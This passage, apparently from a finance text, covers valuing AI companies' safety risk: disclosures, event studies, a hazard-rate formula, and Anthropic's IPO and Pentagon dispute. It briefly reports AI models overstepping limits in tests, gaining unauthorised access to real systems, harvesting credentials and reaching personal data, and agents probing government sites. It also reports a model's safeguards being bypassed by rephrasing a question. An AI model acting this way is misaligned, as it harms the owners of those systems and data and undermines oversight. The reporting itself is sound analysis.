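1. **Is the risk specific?** Replace the company's name with a competitor's. If the sentence would be just as true, it tells you little about this company.
2. **Has it already happened?** Search news reports, court records and the company's own safety reports for events that the filing describes with "may" or "could".
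3. **Is it quantified?** Anthropic's "large and growing share" of code could mean 40% or 95%, and the second would leave far less work for humans to fall back on if the models failed.
4. **What is the company doing about it?** Give more credit for measures that an outsider can check, such as independent testing, than for a statement that safeguards exist.
5. **What changed since the last filing?** Compare the two texts with software and look for new incidents, deleted promises, and places where "could" has become "has". Then ask whether the business changed more than the wording did.

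A newly listed company has no earlier annual report, but it usually amends its prospectus before selling shares. Anthropic filed an amendment with its third-quarter results on 2 November, according to a CNBC article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). An investor could compare the risk sections of the original and amended prospectuses, and later compare both with the first annual report.

Meta warns in its 2024 annual report that there is "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services". Mills summarises a disclosure in which Anthropic reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information.

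| Question | Meta's passage | Anthropic's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | No, almost any company using AI could write it | Yes, it describes the tests and what one model did |
| Already happened? | It doesn't say | Yes |
| Quantified? | No | Partly, with a count of models but no failure rate or cost |
| What is the company doing? | Nothing mentioned | It found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks, which helps explain the cause but isn't a remedy |
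| What changed? | Compare with the 2023 report | Compare with the amendment and the first annual report |

Anthropic's passage, unlike Meta's sentence, gives an analyst a reason to change a forecast, though the direct cost of such incidents may be small. If two happened each year, each with a 5% chance of leading to a successful claim, and the average claim cost $200 million, the expected cost would be $20 million a year, which is negligible for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

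The incidents matter more as evidence of how well Anthropic controls its models than for any damage they caused, because a more capable model that escaped a test in the same way could do much more harm. Anthropic found these failures by running difficult tests, and a company that tested less would have fewer to report, so the number of disclosed incidents alone is not a sound basis for ranking developers.

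## Testing whether disclosures and incidents move prices

When a company discloses something new about its AI risks, its share price should soon change. Accidents, public warnings by safety researchers and halts in training should also move the price. An event study measures the reaction by comparing the share's actual return with the return expected without the event. But many AI events move prices too little for the test to detect, or happen on the same day as other news that could also have moved the price.

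### Running the test on one share

The analyst first finds the date the news became public. For example, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of superintelligence, announced the resignation on the evening of 8 September 2026. New York trading had ended for the day, so the event date for US shares is 9 September.

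The next step is to estimate the share's normal return by fitting a line to about a year of daily data:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. *The Price of Permission* (2026) fits this line to the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event, while the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) continues until two days before. Stopping earlier keeps leaked news out of the estimate but also leaves out the share's most recent returns.

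Suppose α is 0.05% and β is 1.2. The share then has these abnormal returns around the news:

| Day | Market | Share | Normal return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.65% | −0.25% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −5.5% | −1.15% | −4.35% |
| Day after | +0.3% | −0.8% | +0.41% | −1.21% |

Adding up the last column gives a cumulative abnormal return of −5.81%. For a company worth $200 billion, that is a loss of $11.6 billion.

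Judging whether the news caused the loss requires knowing how much the share moves on days without news. If its daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 3%, about 95% of them fall within 5.9% (1.96 × 3%) of zero, so a one-day move must exceed 5.9% to be significant at the 5% level. Over three days, the standard deviation grows with the square root of three, to 5.2%, and the threshold rises to 10.2%. The $11.6 billion loss is therefore well within the range expected by chance, both on the day of the news and over the three days.

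Averaging over many events makes the test much more sensitive, because unrelated price movements cancel out. With 30 independent events, the one-day threshold is 5.9% divided by the square root of 30, or about 1.1%.

| Independent events | One-day threshold | Three-day threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 120 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A real effect exactly as large as the threshold would test as significant only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected in a one-day window, the effect would have to be about 8.4% for a single event, or average about 1.5% across 30 events. An insignificant result for one company is therefore very weak evidence about whether investors cared.

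### Correlated events and contaminated benchmarks

AI events are rarely independent. If n abnormal returns have an average correlation of r, the error in their average grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r). With 30 events and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is about 2, which raises the threshold from 1.1% to 2.1%. If one accident makes 30 chipmakers fall on the same day, the correlation might be 0.5, in which case the threshold would be 4.2% and the 30 companies would provide about as much information as two independent events.

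Share prices also swing more when there is news about the company. If daily volatility rises from 3% to 5% around the events, the threshold for 30 independent events goes from 1.1% to 1.8%. An analyst who uses the volatility of quiet days will find too many significant results.

Another error comes from the benchmark. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that AI news about one company often moves the index the analyst compares it with. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work. An index of legal publishers would have fallen too, so subtracting its movement from one publisher's return would have removed part of the effect.

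Suppose a laboratory has a serious accident that causes a chipmaker's share price to fall 6% and an index of AI companies to fall 4%, while the broad market falls 0.5%. The chipmaker's β is 1.2 against the AI index and 1.5 against the broad market. Measured against the AI index, its normal return is −4.8% and its abnormal return is −1.2%. Measured against the broad market, its normal return is −0.75% and its abnormal return is about −5.3%. The first abnormal return measures how much worse the chipmaker did than other AI companies. Estimating what the accident cost the chipmaker's owners requires the second, which measures how much worse it did than shares in general.

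The distortion can also make the effect look too large. When Intel announced delays to its new chips in July 2020, the shares of its rival AMD rose. An index containing AMD would have made Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal return too negative. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the index, trying several benchmarks, and looking at prices within the day. If the news moves the entire market, none of this helps, and the analyst has to compare the market's return with its usual volatility.

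Researchers also often replace extreme returns with less extreme ones, as both *The Price of Permission* and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* do. This sensibly stops one unusual share from dominating an average, but in a study of AI accidents it could understate the rare, huge loss that matters most to an assessor.

### Disclosures that predict volatility

Cao, Liu and colleagues studied the annual reports of US companies from 2010 to 2023. They write in *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile shares and higher option-implied volatility, an estimate of future volatility derived from option prices. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*, disclosures about regulation, competition and ethics were most strongly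 linked to the risk of extreme share price moves.

A disclosure can predict a share's volatility without moving its price. Suppose investors think a share will be worth either 90 or 110 next year, with equal chances. Ignoring discounting, the price is 100. After reading a new filing, they believe AI will either make the company much more profitable or ruin one of its main products, so they now expect 70 or 130. The average is still 100 and the price may not change, although the share has become three times as volatile. An event study would then detect no price reaction, but the price of an option on the share would jump.

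The link also doesn't prove that investors learned anything from the disclosures. Cao and colleagues found that younger companies and those with more AI specialists were more likely to discuss AI, and young technology companies have volatile shares anyway. The companies that discussed AI also grew faster, with sales about 16% higher the following year. Some of their extra volatility may therefore reflect uncertainty about how much they would gain from AI.

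An older study of risk disclosures in general, *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) by Campbell, Chen and colleagues, showed that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that investors took the information into account. Companies that disclosed more risk than expected had more volatile shares and lower market values. This is some evidence that risk sections are not all standard wording, although the study covers the first years in which annual reports had to include them, when companies had fewer old texts to copy.

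*Lazy Prices* by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) suggests that event studies can miss information that investors are slow to notice. It compared each company's filings with its previous ones, from 1995 to 2014. Companies that made substantial changes to the wording had lower stock returns afterwards than those that left it alone, by as much as 1.88% a month after adjustment for other influences. Changes to the risk section were especially informative about later returns. Yet prices hardly reacted when the filings came out. Investors seem to have missed the changes until their consequences appeared in profits or the news.

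Spread over the roughly 21 trading days in a month, a difference of 1.88% is about 0.09% a day. A three-day window around the filing would capture less than 0.3%, far too little to detect in a single company. If a company's stock price does not react to a new AI warning, investors may already have known about the danger or judged it unimportant, or almost none of them may have read the warning. Software now compares filings automatically, so investors may have overlooked fewer changes since 2014.

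### What AI failures have cost shareholders

The broadest evidence on incidents comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value on average. Accuracy failures cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Small companies lost a larger share of their value than big ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones.

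This ranking measures harm to shareholders, not to the public. An inaccurate product may drive away paying customers, while a biased one may mainly hurt people who never bought it, such as rejected job applicants. The difference between small and large companies may be largely arithmetic, since a failure that costs $50 million is 5% of a $1 billion company's value but 0.05% of a $100 billion company's. The study supports including ordinary AI failures in a company's forecast, but failures of customer services are a poor guide to what a catastrophe would cost.

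In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a far larger effect, with five US financial companies losing 21.04% on average after AI incidents. A very large loss at one company could produce that average. For example, the average would be the same if one company lost 85.2% and the other four lost 5% each. The t-statistic would then be about −1.3, and a sample of five needs about −2.8 to be significant.

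These five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than companies without AI incidents. They may already have been in trouble, and investors could have been reacting to bad loans or poor results that came out at about the same time. Looking up the five returns separately, and checking what else each company announced that week, would help show whether this happened. It would be a mistake to apply a 21% loss to a large, healthy bank.

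Durongkadej and colleagues also report that the incidents cost the rest of the financial industry 0.13% over three days. An effect that small is almost impossible to confirm with five events. Even if the industry's abnormal return had a daily standard deviation of only 0.5%, the average three-day loss would have to exceed about 0.8% to be statistically significant.

#### A warning from cyberattacks

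Researchers have studied share prices after cyberattacks for more than 20 years, and many concluded that attacks reliably lower them. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues tested this conclusion on 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. They found the incidents by filtering 106,248 news headlines with software and checking the last few hundred by hand. Their calculation of normal returns accounted for the market's movement, company size, and share price relative to the company's accounting value.

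They then calculated the t-statistics in the usual way and again after correcting for the correlation between companies and the extra volatility around attacks. One version estimates each company separately, and the other estimates all companies together:

| Method | Incidents | Average three-day abnormal return | Usual t-statistic | Corrected t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, all incidents | 167 | −0.74% | −1.86 | −0.70 |
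| Separately, smaller sample | 126 | −0.84% | −2.58 | −1.23 |
| Together, smaller sample | 126 | −0.78% | −2.43 | −1.03 |

The losses are about as large as earlier studies had found, but none remains significant after allowing for correlation between companies and the extra volatility. In the last row, allowing only for correlation shrinks the t-statistic from −2.43 to −1.81, even though the average correlation was only 0.012. Also allowing for the extra volatility shrinks it to −1.03.

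With a corrected t-statistic of −0.70, the results are roughly compatible with anything from a loss of 2.8% to a gain of 1.3%. They don't show that cyberattacks cost shareholders nothing, but they no longer support the confident conclusions of the earlier studies. Research on AI incidents should be checked in the same way, because the incidents cluster in a few technology companies and sometimes affect the whole industry at once.

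Celeny and colleagues found significant losses for one of the ten types of incident they tested, data breaches, which lowered market value by about 1.3%. But with ten independent tests at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 65%. The average loss also overstates the cost of a typical breach. It was $1.9 billion, while the median was $105 million, because a few very large companies account for most of the total.

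*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) is a simpler study whose design could affect its result. It covers 54 filings in which companies told the SEC about a material cyberattack. The companies' shares fell 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it (t = −2.41). But Block did not subtract the market's movement, so a fall in the whole market would count as damage from the attack. Investors can also learn of an attack before the company files.

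The 54 filings came from only 36 companies, several of which had filed two or three times. With the same average and standard deviation but 36 observations, the t-statistic would be about −1.97, just short of significance on a two-sided test. Block also reports that small companies fell 7.49% while larger ones rose 0.43%. But Block sorted companies by their market value when the data was collected, after the attacks, so a company could have ended up in the small group because its shares had fallen.

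### Anthropic's first day of trading

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given investors (Anthropic, 2026). The initial sale of 980 million shares raised about $81.3 billion. The $93.5 billion total given earlier includes another 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy. Trading began the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Irish Times reported a first-day gain of 17%, which implies a closing price of about $97.

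Investors who received shares at the offer price gained 17% that day, while those who bought at the opening price lost about 13%. Neither figure measures how investors reacted to the warning that AI might threaten humanity.

Investors had known about that warning since the prospectus came out, and Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger was also public. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Investors who cared about this danger could have taken it into account long before 19 November.

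The offering had also just been enlarged and priced above its range, which showed that large investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell. The prospectus combined its warnings with the accounts of a very fast-growing company. If investors took $5 off the value of a share because of the warnings and added $20 because of the accounts, the price would show only the net gain of $15.

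A rise of 17% is not unusual. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who compiles the standard statistics on US offerings, puts the average first-day gain since 1980 at close to 19%. Companies and their banks often set the price below what buyers would pay, partly to make sure the whole offering sells.

A proper event study of Anthropic's shares, with a window that starts 250 trading days before the event, needs about a year of prices, so the earliest event it could cover is around November 2027. Until then, an analyst could use a shorter window, but the estimate of the normal return would be less reliable. The first annual report may provide a better test than the prospectus did if it contains a new, specific warning and comes out on a different day from the financial results.

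### Prices around the warnings, the pause and the cryptography scare

AI safety news came unusually often in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main announcements and explains why the effect of each on prices is hard to test.

| News | First chance to trade on it | Main obstacle | Clean test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers warn of extinction, 8–9 September | 9 September | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares | No |
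| Amodei calls for a slowdown, 12 September | 14 September | OpenAI delayed its listing, and oil prices and bond yields rose | No, but the pattern across industries is informative |
| OpenAI pauses training, 25–26 September | 28 September | War news, and separate news about several large companies | No |
| US agencies and eight companies warn about encryption, 2 December | The same evening, for Bitcoin | Rumours and forced selling | Nearly, for Bitcoin |
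| Anthropic and OpenAI confirm weaknesses in encryption, 5 December | The same day for Bitcoin, 7 December for US shares | Markets already knew most of it | Partly for Bitcoin, no for shares |

#### The September warnings

Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger publicly agreed. The news site The Next Web had published Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) before US markets opened on 9 September, so the timing is clear, but it is hard to find a share to test. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, but if such a stake made up 5% of a company's value, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would lower the company's share price by only 0.5%. With a daily volatility of 2%, the move would have to reach 3.9% to be statistically significant.

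The window is also short. Investors had three trading days before Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and a high inflation figure came out on the third, 11 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei over the weekend. On Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.4% and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%, as Choe (2026) reports in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

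Nvidia's fall would probably fail the test. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% that day, so with a β of 1.5 Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.7%, within the 3.9% threshold for a share with 2% daily volatility. SoftBank's fall is too large to be chance, since its threshold would be 7.8% even at a daily volatility of 4%. But Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares until the following year, which delayed SoftBank's chance to cash in. A significant abnormal return shows that something unusual happened, but not which piece of news caused it.

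Comparing industries is more informative than looking at the fall in any one share. Micron, another chipmaker, lost 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). In Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, the analyst Gil Luria gave the plausible explanation that if AI progress slowed, chipmakers would lose orders, while their customers could stop building data centres and keep the cash. Several software companies that AI competitors had threatened also recovered, with Autodesk up 7.8%.

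Investors therefore seem to have been pricing in a slower build-out of AI rather than the catastrophe that Amodei wanted to prevent. Greater fear of extinction would have lowered nearly all shares. In Barro's model, a market fall of 0.5% corresponds to a rise of only about 0.02 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction. Oil prices and the expected rise in interest rates could easily explain a fall of that size by themselves. The model implies that the whole market would have dropped by about a fifth if investors who previously saw no danger had suddenly adopted Hubinger's 10% per decade as a lasting risk.

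#### OpenAI's training pause

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, and hours later it halted the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected more. Investors had to react to both pieces of news together, and neither was a complete surprise. They could also disagree about whether a pause was good or bad, because it delays new products but might prevent an accident that would cost the industry far more.

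On Monday the Nasdaq fell 0.92%. Shares in Micron, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm lost up to 8.7%, while Nvidia gained 1.7%, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart* (2026). Nvidia benefited that day from news of a larger share buyback and a report that China might let companies buy Nvidia's newest chips. Meta fell almost 5% after losing a court case about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Hopes for an agreement between the United States and Iran had also faded, which pushed up oil prices and bond yields. Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, blamed both the war and AI, but daily prices can't show how much each contributed.

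#### Bitcoin and the weaknesses in encryption

Most of Bitcoin's crash came before Anthropic and OpenAI announced, on Saturday 5 December, that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On the evening of Wednesday 2 December, US security agencies and eight technology companies called for faster changes to encryption. Bitcoin then fell from close to $60,000 to just under $51,000, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*.

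A fall of about 15% is five times a daily volatility of 3%, so chance is a very poor explanation. Investors also had a direct reason to sell, because anyone who broke the cryptography behind Bitcoin could steal coins. Of these events, 2 December is therefore the closest to a clean test. However, the statements gave few details, and people could not tell whether the danger came from AI or from quantum computers. Someone also moved 200 bitcoins out of wallets that had been inactive for 17 years, which fed rumours of a theft. The head of the internet company Cloudflare also suggested that the type of cryptography Bitcoin uses would be affected.

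Borrowing by traders made the fall in prices larger. Exchanges close a trader's position when losses use up the money the trader put up. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing the trade publication CoinDesk, reported $4.48 billion of these forced closures in 24 hours. Of this, $3.66 billion was in bets on rising prices, and closing those bets meant selling into a falling market. Part of the decline therefore reflects how much traders had borrowed rather than how likely they thought a theft was.

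The estimated effect also depends heavily on the benchmark. Bitcoin fell about 25% that week, while the CoinDesk 20, an index of major cryptocurrencies, fell about 22%. The same news hit other cryptocurrencies, which depend on similar cryptography. An analyst who subtracted the index's return would therefore find an abnormal return of only −3 percentage points and might wrongly conclude that the scare hardly affected Bitcoin.

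After the announcement on 5 December, Bitcoin rose nearly 8%, from a low of about $41,400 to $44,600. Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and OpenAI researchers had denied a more alarming rumour. The 8% overstates the effect if the low came hours before the announcement, because the test should start from the last price before the announcement, not the lowest price of the week. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, thought the announcement had done little to stop the decline, but the article gives a still higher price of $46,500 on 7 December. Minute-by-minute prices would resolve most of the uncertainty about the announcement's effect.

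Share prices don't provide a comparable test, because US exchanges are closed on Saturdays. The Nasdaq had fallen 2.36% the day before, after a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Matching the announcement with the nearest trading day would wrongly count that fall as a reaction. Monday's prices would be little better, because investors had known about the threat to encryption since Wednesday and had a weekend of other news to absorb.

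## Putting safety and governance into a company's valuation

Share prices react too noisily to AI news to show what a company's safety is worth to its owners. An analyst can estimate it instead by adding the risk of a serious accident to a standard valuation formula:

V = CF / (r − g + λL)

- V is the company's value today.
- CF is its yearly cash flow.
- r is the discount rate, and g is the rate at which the cash flow grows.
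- λ is the hazard rate of a serious accident.
- L is the share of the company's value that such an accident would destroy.

Over a year, shareholders expect to receive CF, gain gV as the company grows, and lose λLV on average to accidents. The price is fair if the total equals the return they require, rV. Solving CF + gV − λLV = rV for V gives the formula. A 2% yearly chance of losing half the company therefore lowers its value as much as cutting annual growth by one percentage point.

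Take a company with a cash flow of 30 and an r − g of 4%. Without accidents it is worth 30 / 0.04 = 750. If λ is 2% and L is 50%, it is worth 30 / 0.05 = 600.

If safety work halved λ to 1% at no cost, the company would be worth 30 / 0.045, or about 667. If the work used up 10% of the cash flow every year, the value would be 27 / 0.045 = 600, the same as before, so shareholders gain only if the work costs less than that. More generally, the most they should pay per year is the reduction in λ, times L, times the company's current value, which here is 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 = 3. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, cutting λ by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth up to $750 million a year if an accident would destroy half its value.

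These figures are for an accident that does not affect the wider economy. If the accident would also make most people poorer, the analyst should multiply λ by the extra value of a dollar in that disaster, which was 7.7 in the earlier example.

### A hazard rate nobody can measure

The result depends heavily on λ. The table keeps the other numbers the same, and its last column gives the largest share of cash flow worth spending to halve λ.

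| Hazard rate per year | Company's value | Value if λ halves at no cost | Most worth spending to halve λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 741 | 745 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 706 | 727 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 667 | 706 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 600 | 667 | 10% |
| 5% | 462 | 571 | 19% |
| 10% | 333 | 462 | 28% |

Past experience can't narrow this range much. If five leading developers had each run powerful models for four years without a serious accident, that record would rule out almost nothing in the table. Even if each had faced a hazard rate of 14% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of them had an accident. Newer models can also do more damage than the ones the record covers.

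It is often better to work backwards from the break-even hazard rate. If a safety programme costs 4% of cash flow and would halve the annual hazard rate λ, it pays for itself whenever λ is above about 0.7%. The analyst then only has to judge whether λ is above or below 0.7%, which is still hard but easier than defending a single figure. It is also hard to know whether the programme would really halve λ.

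The value of reducing accident risk also depends on the discount rate. In *Anthropic*, a June research note for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) used a discount rate of 12% and long-run growth of 3%, so r − g was 9%. With those figures, the accident risk that took 20% off the value in the example takes off only 10%, and halving λ is worth only 5% of cash flow. An investor who discounts the future heavily has less reason to pay to avoid accidents that may be years away.

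Anthropic was then worth $965 billion. Rolfes calculated that this price required free cash flow (the cash left after all costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. A λL of 1% would lower the company's 2030 value by 10%, and four years of accident risk before then would take off roughly another 4%. Together they would reduce the valuation by about $130 billion, which an analyst should subtract only if the 12% doesn't already include a margin for accidents.

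L leaves out the damage that limited liability shifts to victims and taxpayers, so even with a perfect estimate of λ, a company could not work out how safe it ought to be.

### Whether safety pays

Safety can raise a company's value by lowering λ or L, or by increasing its cash flow. The evidence for the first route is mostly indirect. The 120 AI service failures in the previous section lowered companies' values on average, but we can infer little from ordinary failures about the cost of a serious accident.

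Business customers might pay more for a safe model, since they must answer to their own customers and regulators if it leaks data or behaves badly. According to Rolfes, businesses account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 customers pay over $1 million a year. But Rolfes attributes this mainly to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and to the cost of switching away from it, so the figures don't show that customers chose Anthropic for its safety.

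Assessors can learn more from whether buyers accept a higher price for stronger safeguards, or leave after an incident, than from surveys in which buyers say that safety matters, because buyers can say so without spending anything. In studies that compare companies' safety ratings with their valuations, a strong link could mean that richer companies can afford more safety work, rather than that safety work raises valuations.

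For now, it's doubtful that a careful company will pay less for insurance, because insurers have excluded AI damage from many policies and can't discount cover they no longer sell.

A reputation for safety may help with recruitment. When Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, so Anthropic's position appeals to at least some people it might want to hire. The same reputation can also lead staff to leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September shows that people who care about the dangers of AI may quit when they think their employer is adding to them.

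Safety work has a direct cost, but the delay it causes can cost a company more. At a discount rate of 12%, delaying all future cash flows by three months lowers a company's value by about 2.8%. If every new model spends three months in testing while work on the next one continues, the company bears this loss only once. But if customers sign long contracts with a rival during those months, the loss is larger and may be permanent.

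Anthropic's plans suggest that it takes this danger seriously. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic expected slowing down to raise its value, it wouldn't need its rivals to slow down too. It may also be waiting for them because it believes that one company slowing down would do little to make the world safer.

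### What the Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is a test of what happens when a developer refuses a powerful customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, and wanted terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

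In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product the government relies on.

How much the designation could cost Anthropic depended on whom it covered. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, which would have put contractors across the economy off limits. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

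Measured narrowly, the loss was small. Even if all $200 million had been revenue for a single year, it would have been 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, which Rolfes puts at $14 billion. Annualised revenue rose to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, and the number of customers paying more than $1 million a year roughly doubled in two months. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion at the time of the dispute to $965 billion by June.

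Anthropic might have grown even faster without the fight, so these figures can't show that the fight did no harm to its business. But they are hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers. They also can't show that the refusal attracted customers, since demand for AI coding tools was growing quickly anyway.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the department itself had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June. This weakens the argument that switching costs protect Anthropic's revenue. Most customers are not under a presidential order to switch, but the episode shows that a large organisation can move most of its AI work in a few months if it has to.

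#### Two courts, two answers

A federal judge ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal, according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, and barred the government from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from federal work, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

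Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. By law, challenges to this type of exclusion go directly to that appeals court, so Anthropic can regain access to other agencies and still be shut out of military supply chains.

The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it publicly supported AI regulation. The majority also accepted that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and more than once they had stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

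This reasoning should interest investors more than the lost contract. The objection is that a safeguard under the supplier's control is a danger to the buyer, and any customer that needs a model to work in an emergency could raise it. A developer could reduce the problem by telling customers exactly what its models will refuse to do, but could eliminate it only by giving up the restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the prospectus passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers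 might demand extra contractual protections or not buy at all.

An analyst can turn these possibilities into a rough estimate. The probabilities and losses below are only an illustration:

| Outcome | Probability | Cash flow lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exclusion ends and military work returns | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| The exclusion stays but affects only military contracts | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
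| The exclusion stays and other customers leave too | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |

The total is 2%, or about $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price. Three quarters of that total comes from the least likely outcome, so the analyst should spend more time asking commercial customers about their plans than predicting the court's decision.

The refusal might still have been good business. In the example at the start of this section, giving up 1% of cash flow pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. An attack on the wrong target by a fully autonomous weapon could be such an accident, but nobody can say whether the refusal lowered Anthropic's risk by that much.

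### When the government switches off a product

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the ban. They had reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House.

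This seems to support the claim that better safeguards bring lighter regulation, since a model that resisted the trick might have stayed on sale. However, Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, complained that the government's decision process was neither open nor public. If regulators don't compare models by a known standard, a company can't count on them to reward the safest model.

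The technology analyst David Linthicum expected the two sides to resolve their dispute within 48 hours and have another six weeks later. If that pattern continued, with the affected models offline for two days every six weeks, and those models brought in 40% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about 1.9% of its revenue. Most of its computing costs would continue, so nearly all of the lost revenue would come out of cash flow. If cash flow were 30% of revenue, roughly what Rolfes expects of a mature business with Anthropic's margins, it would fall by about 6%, and the formula would lower the company's value by the same percentage.

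The company could also lose foreign customers. Linthicum thought some might switch to models built in their own countries, and customers in Europe or Asia have good reason to worry about a supplier whose models the US government can shut off. These losses would continue after the models came back online, so an analyst who counted only the days offline would miss them.

Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards. Revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth" by the company's standards. The commentary attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's, and also mentions possible seasonal effects and problems with how Fable retains customers' data. With so many possible causes, nobody can tell from the quarterly figures how much the June restrictions cost the company.

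### Who could stop an unsafe release

A safety policy lowers the hazard rate only if someone will enforce it when doing so is expensive. An analyst therefore needs to know who chooses a company's directors, who can overrule them, and whether anyone has both the power and the incentive to stop a profitable product.

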